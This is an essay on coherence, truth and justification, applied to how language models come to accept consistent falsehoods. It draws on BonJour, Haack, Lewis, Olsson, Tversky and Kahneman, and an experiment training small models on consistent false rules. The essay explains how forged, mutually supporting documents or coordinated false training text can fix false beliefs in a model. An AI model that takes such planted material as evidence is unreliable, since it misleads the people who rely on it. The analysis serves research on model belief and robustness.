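# How language models come to accept consistent falsehoods

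## Truth, justification and what a language model can be said to believe

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people rely on them for facts, summaries and advice. Such a model works mostly from text that people or other programs wrote. It can easily compare statements with each other, but checking them against the things they describe is harder, and often it has no way to do so.

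Suppose someone gives a model three documents about a footbridge. An inspector's memo reports corrosion in the supports, the minutes of a council meeting cite the memo and record a vote to close the bridge, and a newspaper story quotes both. One person made up all three documents, and the bridge is open. If a user asks why the bridge closed, a model that answers from the documents will name the corrosion, which is a correct reading of them.

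The case is imaginary, but a real model could be in a similar position. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that people control a large language model's evidence through its training data and prompts, and could in principle trick it into terrible beliefs. They compare this position to that of Descartes' demon, an imagined deceiver who gives a mind false experiences of the world.

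### What truth is and what justifies a belief

Philosophers have long argued over how much agreement among statements matters. These arguments tend to mix the question of what it means for a statement to be true with the question of what justifies someone in believing it.

Correspondence and coherence are rival theories of truth. On the correspondence theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what people say or believe is true if it corresponds to the way things actually are. On the coherence theory, according to the encyclopedia's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, the truth of a proposition consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions. A correspondence theorist would say the minutes are false because people are walking across the footbridge. A coherence theorist has to say which set of propositions counts, and would surely ask for a larger one than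 three documents, but would still judge the minutes by whether they cohere with other propositions.

Justification differs from truth, because a justified belief can be false. A passenger who has read the timetable can be justified in believing that a train is coming, even if the railway cancelled it ten minutes ago. Foundationalism and coherentism are rival accounts of where justification comes from. Foundationalists hold that it rests on some beliefs whose own justification does not come from other beliefs. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by its place in a set of beliefs that fit together well, meaning that they do not contradict one another and that they support or explain one another.

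A person can hold a coherence theory of justification without holding a coherence theory of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most modern coherentists either accept that truth is correspondence to facts or take the notion of truth for granted. The American philosopher Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that if truth were correspondence to objective facts, coherence would be no test of it, so anyone who keeps coherence as the test should also accept it as the nature of truth. One can instead keep correspondence and treat coherence as evidence that sometimes misleads, and then ask how often and when it does.

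The phrase "correspondence view of justification" is loose usage. Correspondence is a relation between a statement and the world, and people can check it only by looking, measuring or asking, all of which produce more beliefs. People who use the phrase usually mean foundationalism, or simply that claims should be checked against the facts. For language models, it is more useful to separate truth from justification and then ask whether a method that checks only how well statements fit together arrives at statements that fit the world.

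### The regress of reasons

Coherentism is usually introduced through a puzzle about reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Lucy believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam. Her reasons are other beliefs, about her earlier results and her preparation, and those beliefs need reasons too. The chain could go on for ever, which no finite mind can manage, or end at a belief with no support, which looks arbitrary. Foundationalists end it at beliefs supported by something other than a belief. Descartes wanted these to be self-evident, but very little of what people know follows from self-evident truths. Later foundationalists settled for experience, which gives a belief some support but leaves it open to correction. Donald Davidson complained that they had never explained how an experience can justify a belief.

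The remaining possibility is that the chain of justification forms a loop. If C rests on B, B on A, and A on C, the chain won't persuade anyone who doubts C. Harvard University's *Lecture 17* (2025), a handout for an epistemology course, distinguishes two coherentist replies. Linear coherentists accept the loop and deny that it is a fault. Holistic coherentists deny that justification travels along a chain at all. They hold that justification belongs first to the whole system of beliefs, if it is coherent enough, and that a single belief is justified by being part of that system. Laurence BonJour's book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) is the best-known defence of this view. A belief must also contribute to the system's coherence, since an otherwise coherent system could contain a belief unconnected to the rest.

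The holistic reply stops the regress, but the forged folder fits its account of justification uncomfortably well. The memo, the minutes and the news story support one another, and no single document has to support all the others.

Two standard objections state this problem in general terms. The isolation objection is that coherence is only a relation among beliefs, so a set of beliefs might count as justified while being "utterly out of contact with the world that it purports to describe", as BonJour himself puts it (quoted in Hauptli, 2013, *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*). The alternative systems objection is that any coherent system could have equally coherent alternatives that are incompatible with it. The forger could write another folder in which a flood carried the bridge away. Both folders would be coherent and at most one could be true, but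 a reader who judged only by coherence would have no ground for choosing between them. If coherence were sufficient for justification, either story would be justified for whoever believed it.

### Letting the world in

BonJour anticipated both objections, and his theory allows the world to cause a belief that the rest of the person's belief system justifies. For example, a person glances at a desk and believes that there is a red book on it, without inferring this from anything. BonJour called such beliefs cognitively spontaneous. Hauptli (2013) explains in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* how the theory justifies such a belief. The person holds that this is a spontaneous visual belief of a certain kind, that the viewing conditions are suitable, and that beliefs of this kind in these conditions are very likely to be true. It follows that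 there is probably a red book on the desk.

Under BonJour's Observation Requirement, any system of beliefs about the world must contain spontaneous beliefs and credit some of them with reliability. Someone must also actually hold the system over time. BonJour used these conditions to argue that coherence points to truth, an argument Hauptli lays out in notes on the book's eighth chapter. If observations keep coming in, a coherent but badly mistaken system should soon run into beliefs it cannot absorb, and it will have to change or lose its coherence. When a system takes in observations for years and stays coherent and stable, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world.

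The argument is good, but it depends entirely on the observations being real. BonJour had written that the requirement secures "at least apparent input from the world", and Hauptli objects that apparent input is not enough. In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) agrees, conceding that a thoroughgoing coherentism can contain apparent input but cannot guarantee that the input is real. A rival system can include the belief that spontaneous observations occur in it and are reliable, just as it can include any other belief. In 1985, BonJour had replied that an invented system would not stay coherent once someone tried to live by it. He now saw that this reply assumed people are directly aware of their own beliefs and how they arise, which a coherentist is not entitled to assume.

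The philosopher Susan Haack had put the point as a dilemma, and *Reply to BonJour* (Haack, 1997) restates it. If the requirement asks only that we believe some of our beliefs come from experience, it is coherentist, but it doesn't connect justification to the world. If it asks that some beliefs actually come from experience, it makes that connection, but justification is no longer a relation among beliefs alone. BonJour's 1997 paper left open what should replace coherentism, and his later work favored foundationalism.

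The footbridge example shows how the dilemma applies to text. The inspector's memo may well say that the inspector stood under the bridge on a Tuesday and saw rust. Within the folder, this sentence serves as an observation that explains the vote and supports the news story, even though nobody stood under the bridge. For a reader who has only the documents, a reported observation is just another statement.

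Haack's own theory, which she named foundherentism, takes something from each side. In Partisan Review (1995) she compared a person's evidence to a crossword. The clues correspond to experience, and the entries already filled in correspond to background beliefs. A solver who writes an answer at 1 down relies on the clue and on how well the letters fit with 2 across. Confidence in either entry can raise confidence in the other, so no class of entries is basic. But a grid of real words that cross perfectly is not a solution if the solver ignored the clues. Haack likewise holds that the evidence for a justified belief must include some experience. How far the belief is justified depends on how well the evidence supports it, how secure the supporting reasons are apart from that belief, and how much of the relevant evidence the person has taken in.

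BonJour thought this promising but complained that Haack had asserted a link between raw experience and statements without explaining it. She answered that she was describing the standards people already use when they say that they saw the bird in good light from ten feet away. She also says that if a demon were deceiving us, our standards of justification would break down, but nothing else could indicate the truth either, so the hypothesis is idle. That seems right for people, but it is harder to accept for a language model, because somebody always chooses the documents it is given.

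### Three things that "coherent" can mean

Logical consistency is the weakest kind of fit between statements. A set of statements is consistent if they could all be true together. Unrelated statements easily meet this standard, and so does any careful lie. Even this weak test can't be applied to all of a mind's beliefs. Hauptli repeats a calculation that an ideal computer would take about twenty billion years to check 138 independent propositions by truth table.

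Explanatory coherence requires more than logical consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three statements as an example: John was at the scene of the robbery, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum in the bank the next day. None follows logically from the other two, but they cohere because John's committing the robbery would explain them all. The philosopher Paul Thagard turned this idea into a procedure. A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, but less strongly the more additional hypotheses it needs, and contradictory statements conflict. The procedure divides statements into accepted and rejected so as to satisfy as many of these constraints as possible. Thagard also gives observation reports some acceptability of their own, which makes his theory mildly foundationalist. Many coherentists have come to hold a similar view, in which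 coherence adds to the credibility that some beliefs already have.

Probabilistic coherence has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In one, a person's degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, so that 70% confidence in rain goes with 30% confidence in no rain. In the other, statements cohere if each makes the others more probable. Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999 to measure this mutual support by dividing the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities:

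C(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

If n reports all say the same thing, A, the formula gives 1 / P(A)ⁿ⁻¹. Three reports of something with a probability of one half therefore score 4, while three reports of something with a probability of one in a hundred score 10,000. On this measure, agreement on an unlikely story is more coherent than agreement on a likely one. Whether it is also better evidence depends on how the reports came about, which the measure does not take into account.

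### Weights and context

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. In pretraining, a program shows the model passages from a large collection of text and adjusts the weights slightly each time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training then adjusts the same weights for other purposes. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. What the model has stored in its weights after training is called its parametric knowledge. Its context is the text that precedes its answer, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The context can change the answers a great deal without changing the weights, which is called in-context learning.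 The forged folder was in the context. If the forger's documents had been in the training data instead, any lasting effect would be in the weights.

### What a model can be said to believe

Whether a model "believes" its statements about the bridge depends on what the word means. Here, without any claim about consciousness, a model's belief is what it states, acts on and represents internally as true. A model can do one of these without the others. For example, a model playing a character in a story may state things that it doesn't represent as true.

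Herrmann and Levinstein look for a representation inside the model that plays the role of belief. They are not persuaded by the common objection that a model merely predicts text, because humans track the truth in some domains even though evolution selected them for reproduction. They propose four standards for such a representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

To meet the standard of accuracy, the representation must be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence requires it to respect logic and stay consistent under rephrasing, so that a high reading for "Paris is in France" comes with a low one for "Paris is not in France". Uniformity requires that one way of reading the representation work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires that the model draw on the representation to produce its answers. A researcher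 can test use by altering the representation and checking whether the answers change. If pushing "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain, its answer depended at least partly on the representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein have evidence that no single standard for belief is enough. Other researchers had trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original examples but not in the new ones. Searching for truth in a model by looking for consistency has a similar weakness, because other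 properties, such as "most Westerners believe this" or "this is true in a certain fictional world", can also behave consistently across a set of sentences.

The choice of accuracy over reasonableness matters for the footbridge case because a deceived model could draw sensible conclusions from its evidence and still have wholly false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that requiring only sensible conclusions may be philosophically more attractive, but they prefer accuracy because it is easier to check and because true beliefs explain a model's success. Their standard still allows for false beliefs, because researchers would find the representation using questions with settled answers and then use it to identify the model's mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change during a conversation, which is when the forged folder has its effect. They also thought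 that behaviour offered little evidence of belief, since the models of 2024 did no long-term planning. Models now carry out long tasks with software tools, so their actions are better evidence than they were.

### Whether models owe consistency

A person who believes both that a bridge is open and that it is closed has made a mistake, but it is less obvious that the same is true of a language model. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that the answer depends on how the model was trained.

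Their argument depends on what counts as success for a mental state. Belief aims at truth, so a false belief is defective just by being false. Imagining doesn't aim at truth, so someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. A model that has only been pretrained has been optimized to match its training text. A false internal picture of the world that helped it do this would not be a failure, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that its internal states are not beliefs. Those states don't have to be consistent either. Humans learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but the model learns from text that is full of them, and a faithful copy of inconsistent text will be inconsistent.

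Post-training can change this. If it rewards truthful answers, representing the truth becomes part of the function of the model's internal states. The demand for consistency then applies, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. Responding to the world through a camera might have the same effect on a model. That would be one form of grounding, which means any link that lets the world, and not only other text, correct what a model accepts.

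Hofweber and colleagues extend the argument to degrees of belief. They measure a model's confidence in a claim by asking the model whether the claim is true, then dividing the probability of a "yes" in any wording by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If 60% of the probability goes to forms of yes, 20% to forms of no and the rest to evasions, the model's confidence is 75%. These confidence levels need not obey the rules of probability, but a model that aims at truth does better if they do. Suppose it has 60% confidence in a claim and 60% in its denial. If the error is the squared distance from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Confidence of 50% in each gives a total of 0.50, so the incoherent pair has the larger error whether the claim is true or false. The measure depends on what a model reveals in its answers, so it fails for a model that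 lies.

The weak point is the step from ratings to truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they take to be true. Post-training may therefore tie a model to its raters' opinions rather than to the facts. A practical difficulty is that when a post-trained model contradicts itself, its answers alone do not show whether it is failing at consistency or succeeding at reproducing inconsistent text.

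Even if the demand for consistency does apply, it offers limited protection against falsehood. Suppose a model learned in training that the footbridge is open, and then reads the memo in the folder, which says otherwise. It cannot consistently accept both claims, but it can become consistent by rejecting either one, including the true claim it learned in training.

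## When agreement among statements is evidence that they are true

The three documents about the footbridge agree. How they came to agree determines whether this is evidence that the bridge is closed. Courts have the same problem with witnesses, who are also the example in most philosophical work on agreement.

In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis described the basic case, in which several people who are not very trustworthy tell the same story without having spoken to one another. In a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that their agreement makes the story highly probable, even though each report adds little on its own and the story may have been improbable to begin with. If the witnesses are telling the truth, that is enough to explain why they agree. False witnesses would hardly ever agree by chance, because each could have told any one of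 an enormous number of stories. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a very large lot every time.

### Counting reports

Probability theory shows how much the agreement is worth. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a report is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the reports are independent given the facts, then

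posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

where the prior odds are those before any report, the posterior odds are those after all of them, and each LR is one report's likelihood ratio.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the footbridge is closed, and someone asks passers-by who remember it only vaguely. If it is closed, 60% of them would say so. If it is open, 40% would still say it is closed. Each report of a closure has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. A single report raises the probability from 1% to about 1.5%. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability to about 37%, and twenty raise it to about 97%.

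Lewis wanted to use this reasoning to justify trust in memory. He held that nobody can say how credible a single memory is, and that nobody needs to, as long as it has some credibility. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, objects that the amount of credibility matters. With a ratio of 1.5, twelve agreeing reports are enough to make the closure more likely than not. With a ratio of 1.05, it takes 95, and twenty reports leave the probability below 3%. Someone who knows only that the ratio is above 1 therefore can't tell whether twenty agreeing memories are strong or weak evidence.

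### What independence requires

If nine of the ten passers-by repeat what the first one said, the probability stays at about 1.5%. Once the first has spoken, the others would say the same thing whether the bridge was open or closed, so the ratio for each of them is 1. Lewis remarked that if arranged agreement counted as evidence, unreliable reporters who got together to agree on a story would be "working in the interest of truth".

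The multiplication therefore needs source independence, which means that, given the facts, one source's report does not depend on another's. For two reports E₁ and E₂ of a claim A, the condition is

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

If someone already knows whether the bridge is closed, hearing the first passer-by does not change what they should expect the second to say.

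One report can make another more likely even when the two are independent in the relevant sense. In Olsson's example, Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal, which makes it more likely that Helen will say Robert has a gun. Peter's report makes it more probable that Robert is a criminal, criminals more often own guns, and Helen is somewhat reliable about guns. The two reports still count as independent because they are connected only through the facts about Robert.

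Independence also comes in degrees. Suppose the second passer-by copies the first half the time and otherwise answers from memory. After a first report that the bridge is closed, the second passer-by will agree 80% of the time if it is closed and 70% of the time if it is open. The second report has a ratio of about 1.14, instead of the 1.5 it would have if it were independent. Sources can depend on each other without meeting, for example if both passers-by read the same mistaken notice.

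### Reports that are worthless one at a time

Lewis insisted that each witness must have some initial credibility. BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's own example showed the opposite. He claimed that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will establish their story even if no single report deserves any belief on its own. His coherentist theory required coherence to justify beliefs that had no initial credibility.

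Lewis was right under the definition of independence above. The philosopher Michael Huemer proved this in 1997 for witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different things. A report that leaves the probability of a claim unchanged is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the reports are independent, we can multiply their ratios, and the product is also 1, so the reports together leave the probability unchanged.

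If two witnesses each draw a name from a hat containing the names of ten suspects, the chance that both draw Smith is one in a hundred whether or not Smith is guilty. Their agreement is therefore not evidence of Smith's guilt. Lewis's witnesses are different because they might be telling the truth, which makes each report some evidence on its own.

Huemer later decided that this proof does not refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of a 2011 paper, he argues that the independence condition is stronger than coherentists need. It was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other, but a weaker condition also excludes them. The weaker condition requires that, once the first witness has asserted the claim, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Under this condition, two reports that provide no evidence individually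 can together support the claim.

Such witnesses would have to behave oddly. Suppose each has a 50% chance of reporting that the bridge is closed, whether or not it is. Suppose also that they give the same answer 80% of the time if the bridge is closed, but only 20% if it is open. One report is then no evidence either way. Two reports of a closure have a probability of 40% if the bridge is closed and 10% if it is open, which is a ratio of 4. The probabilities are the same when neither witness reports a closure, so that would also be evidence that the bridge is closed.

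Huemer noticed this consequence and proposed a different definition, under which a report is worthless by itself if it leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness does not confirm it. This removes the odd result, but it also brings back much of what Lewis required. If the second witness confirms the first report, the probability goes up, and otherwise it stays where it was. The first report must therefore have raised the probability a little before the second witness spoke, which is the initial credibility that BonJour said was unnecessary. The weaker condition also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it includes the claim that the second report is evidence once the first has been given.

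Other defenders of coherentism give the witness case less weight. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, accepts that witnesses need some individual credibility. He argues that coherentists deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, but that this does not commit them to giving each belief no individual credibility. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, argues that BonJour's claim need not fail in Thagard's model of explanatory coherence, which does not use probabilities.

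### Agreement on an unlikely detail

Reports that are worthless on their own can gain value together in a more natural way, by agreeing on incidental details. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the impossibility proof does not apply to such testimonies.

Suppose, for example, that each of two witnesses is equally likely to be honest or a liar. An honest witness reports correctly whether Smith was the robber and what vehicle the robber drove. A liar reverses the truth about Smith and invents the vehicle, picking at random from a thousand. One accusation of Smith is no evidence of his guilt, because an honest witness would make it if he is guilty and a liar would make it if he is innocent. Two accusations are no better if nobody asks about the vehicle. But suppose both witnesses mention the same green hearse. Two honest witnesses would always agree on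 the vehicle, while two liars would agree only once in a thousand times, so the joint testimony is 1,000 times as likely if Smith is guilty as if he is innocent. The witnesses are independent given all the facts, including the vehicle, but the proof needed them to be independent given only whether Smith is guilty, and they are not.

In this case the detail matters because it reveals what kind of source each witness is. The same thing can happen when the witnesses agree on only one claim, if nobody knows beforehand how reliable they are. Suppose each of two witnesses has a 10% chance of having seen a culprit and naming the right person. Otherwise the witness picks a name at random. All the suspects are equally likely to be guilty, and both witnesses name the same one. The result depends on how many suspects there are:

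| Number of suspects | Shogenji's measure of coherence | Chance that the named suspect is guilty | Chance that a given witness saw the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 60% | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 33% | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 93% | 92% |

When two witnesses name the same suspect, their agreement is better evidence that they saw the culprit if there are many suspects. Witnesses who are guessing agree half the time when there are two suspects, so agreement is almost no evidence that they saw anything. Guessers almost never agree when there are a thousand, so two witnesses who do agree probably saw the culprit, which is Lewis's point about the white marble. But the chance that the named suspect is guilty first falls, from 60% with two suspects to 33% with ten, because each suspect is less likely to be guilty at the outset and the agreement does not yet make up for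 it. Over the same range, the statements become five times as coherent by Shogenji's measure.

### Why no measure of coherence always tracks probability

This fall is an instance of a general result that Olsson proved in a 2005 book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. When two independent witnesses assert the same thing, a measure of coherence may score their agreement differently depending on how probable the claim was beforehand. For any such measure, there is some prior chance of the witnesses being reliable at which a more coherent pair of reports is less likely to be true than a less coherent pair.

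A measure can avoid this result by giving every case of full agreement the same score. One such measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one of them is, and it gives the maximum score of 1 in every row of the table. But Olsson had already found that this measure can give better evidence a lower score. Suppose that in one case two people report that a die came up one, and in another 99 people report a one and a hundredth reports "one or two". The second group gets the lower score because its members don't fully agree, yet their reports are obviously better evidence of a one.

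Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, reach a similar conclusion for sources whose reliability is known. They ask whether more coherent information is always more credible when other things are equal, and they make the comparison as fair as they can. All the sources are independent and equally reliable, and the two sets of statements are equally likely to be wholly true before anyone reports them. The sets differ only in how they are likely to go wrong:

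| | None false | One false | Two false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Second set | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

If L is the likelihood ratio of each report, every false statement makes the reports L times less probable. The probability that all three statements are true, once three sources have reported them, is therefore

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/L + a₂/L² + a₃/L³)

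where a₀ to a₃ are the four figures in a row of the table. With a ratio of 10, the second set comes out at 65% and the first at 61%. With a ratio of 2, the order reverses, and the first set has 17% against 15% for the second. Good sources rarely make two mistakes, so the main danger is a single false statement, which is more likely in the first set. Poor sources may easily make two, and the second set has a 70% chance of containing exactly two false statements.

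A measure that calculates coherence from the probabilities of the statements has to rank the two sets the same way in both situations, because only the reliability of the sources has changed. Whichever set it ranks higher, there is a level of reliability at which that set is less likely to be true. If it ranks them equally, it is wrong at both levels. Bovens and Hartmann found no such conflict for pairs of statements with the same prior probability of being jointly true. They think the weakest assumption in the general argument is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

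Huemer challenges two other assumptions. The first is that coherence depends only on what the statements say. If one witness asserts something twice, the contents are the same as when two witnesses each assert it once, but only the two witnesses agree in the relevant sense. The second assumption concerns what "other things equal" means. Huemer thinks it should require each statement in one set to have the same prior probability as its counterpart in the other, and the proof fails under this requirement. Schupbach has shown that coherence is a guide to truth under some plausible conditions of this sort.

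Adding such conditions has a drawback. With Shogenji's measure, fixing the separate probabilities of the statements fixes the denominator, so a more coherent set is by definition one that was more likely to be wholly true in the first place. Olsson objects that coherence can then no longer vary on its own.

Despite these results, coherence can still be a rough guide to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence usually came with higher probability, for almost all established measures of coherence. But the simulations assume independent sources with some credibility, so their results don't apply to a story that one person made up.

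### Why a detailed story can mislead

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield gave a simpler argument against coherence in 1994, using a detective story that Olsson retells. A detective has strong evidence that Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, including a motive and several credible witnesses. Another credible witness reports seeing Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness mistook for him. Believing in the twin removes the conflict, so the detective's beliefs fit together better, but it also adds a belief that could be false. A set of beliefs that includes the twin cannot be more probable than the same set without that belief, so Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence does not lead to truth.

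The arithmetic is correct, but the detective added the twin to the story because of evidence. Luc Bovens and Olsson (2002) point out that a fair comparison has to include the evidence for each belief. After finding evidence of the twin, the detective can be more confident in the whole story than in the shorter story before the discovery. Merricks also notes in *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995) that the argument judges the belief system as a whole. The discovery makes Dunnit's guilt more probable, even though the complete account includes more claims that could be false.

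Klein and Warfield's argument applies fully when a storyteller adds details without adding evidence. Suppose a story has five details, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it. The probability that the whole story is true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A listener may still find the story more convincing with each detail, because each one fits what came before.

Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how strong this effect is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they told 142 students about Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and had cared deeply about discrimination. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake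 the conjunction fallacy, and argued that people judge how well a description matches their picture of Linda and mistake that for how probable it is.

A causal link between two statements can have the same effect. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students mistakenly thought it more likely that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, so that neither helped to explain the other, the error rate fell to 29%.

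Experts made similar mistakes about the future. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47% on average. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, even though both events now had to happen.

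Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect with a fictional suspect, Mr. P. Among students who read the suggestion that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked this as more likely than that he was a drug addict. Among those whose version added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a lawyer who guesses at a missing motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, even though the guess can only lower the case's probability.

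The mistake doesn't seem to come only from misreading the questions, such as taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman had students rate each statement separately on a scale, which gives them less reason to read it that way, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Even when students chose which statement to bet on, 56% made the mistake. In medical versions of the problem, physicians ranked a pair of symptoms above one of the two alone in 91% of cases on average. Of 62 physicians asked, 60 said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms as well.

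Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to bring the error out, so the percentages do not show how often people make it in ordinary life. The wording makes a large difference. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. The rate dropped to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and then how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack.

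## What next-word prediction learns from true and false text

Consistent but unsupported details can make a false story more convincing to people. Whether something similar happens to a language model depends partly on what it learns from the mixture of true and false statements in its pretraining data.

Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

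L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)]

Here x is a passage drawn from the training text, p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it, and E is the average over all such passages. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

The formula doesn't depend on whether x is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, explains that statements in the training text aren't labelled "true" or "false". Suppose the footbridge is open, but 70% of the passages about it say that it is closed, 30% say that it is open, and nothing else in them helps to predict which word comes next. A model that gives "closed" a probability of 70% and "open" a probability of 30% has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that gives "open" a probability of 99% has an average loss of 3.23. Further training would move the second model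 towards the first.

Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads to some errors even if every training sentence is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there just once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. But in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. A model should learn a repeated falsehood as well as a repeated fact, however, and Kalai and colleagues list such copied errors under "garbage in, garbage out".

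The simplest expectation is that a model repeats the statements that appear most often in its training text. It may often produce true statements just because people write them more often than false ones. To find out whether anything else favors true statements, an experimenter has to make true and false statements equally common in the training text.

### Equal amounts of truth and error

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. The models were transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, or weights.

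In one version of the training text, the errors were random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a random error might give 2x + 11. In the other version, one false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c, for instance, would turn the same expression into 2x + 5.

Researchers usually test such models by checking how often the correct solution gets a higher probability than one wrong solution. This pairwise measure is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and that ten wrong solutions are possible. It gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov instead adds up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

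share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions there are.

| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pairwise measure | Consistent false rule: share | Consistent false rule: share, equal lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
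| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest model gave the correct solution nine percentage points more probability than its frequency in training. The smaller models showed no preference for it. Small models also spread probability over wrong answers that never occurred in training, so their low scores don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test with no false solutions, the 3.5-million-parameter model put only 64.1% of its probability on the correct answer, compared with 99.7% for the largest. On a second set of problems, the largest model put 59.4% on the correct solution, and models with 12 million or more parameters showed a preference for it.

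The correct solutions had no advantage at any size over solutions that followed the consistent false rules. The shares of 43.5 to 48.8% are slightly below half because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares are close to 50%.

Random errors are unlikely to match one another, like the accounts of C. I. Lewis's independent false witnesses. Errors that follow a false rule are consistent, like the accounts of witnesses who agreed on a story beforehand, and a model can learn that rule as easily as the truth.

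The 86-million-parameter models also differed in the solutions they wrote. Those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained with a false rule got 35.5%. This gap can arise without a preference for truth, because the models wrote the most probable continuation at each step. A correct answer can be the most probable simply because the wrong ones split the remaining probability. Whatever the cause, scattered errors do less damage to the answers a user sees than coordinated errors do.

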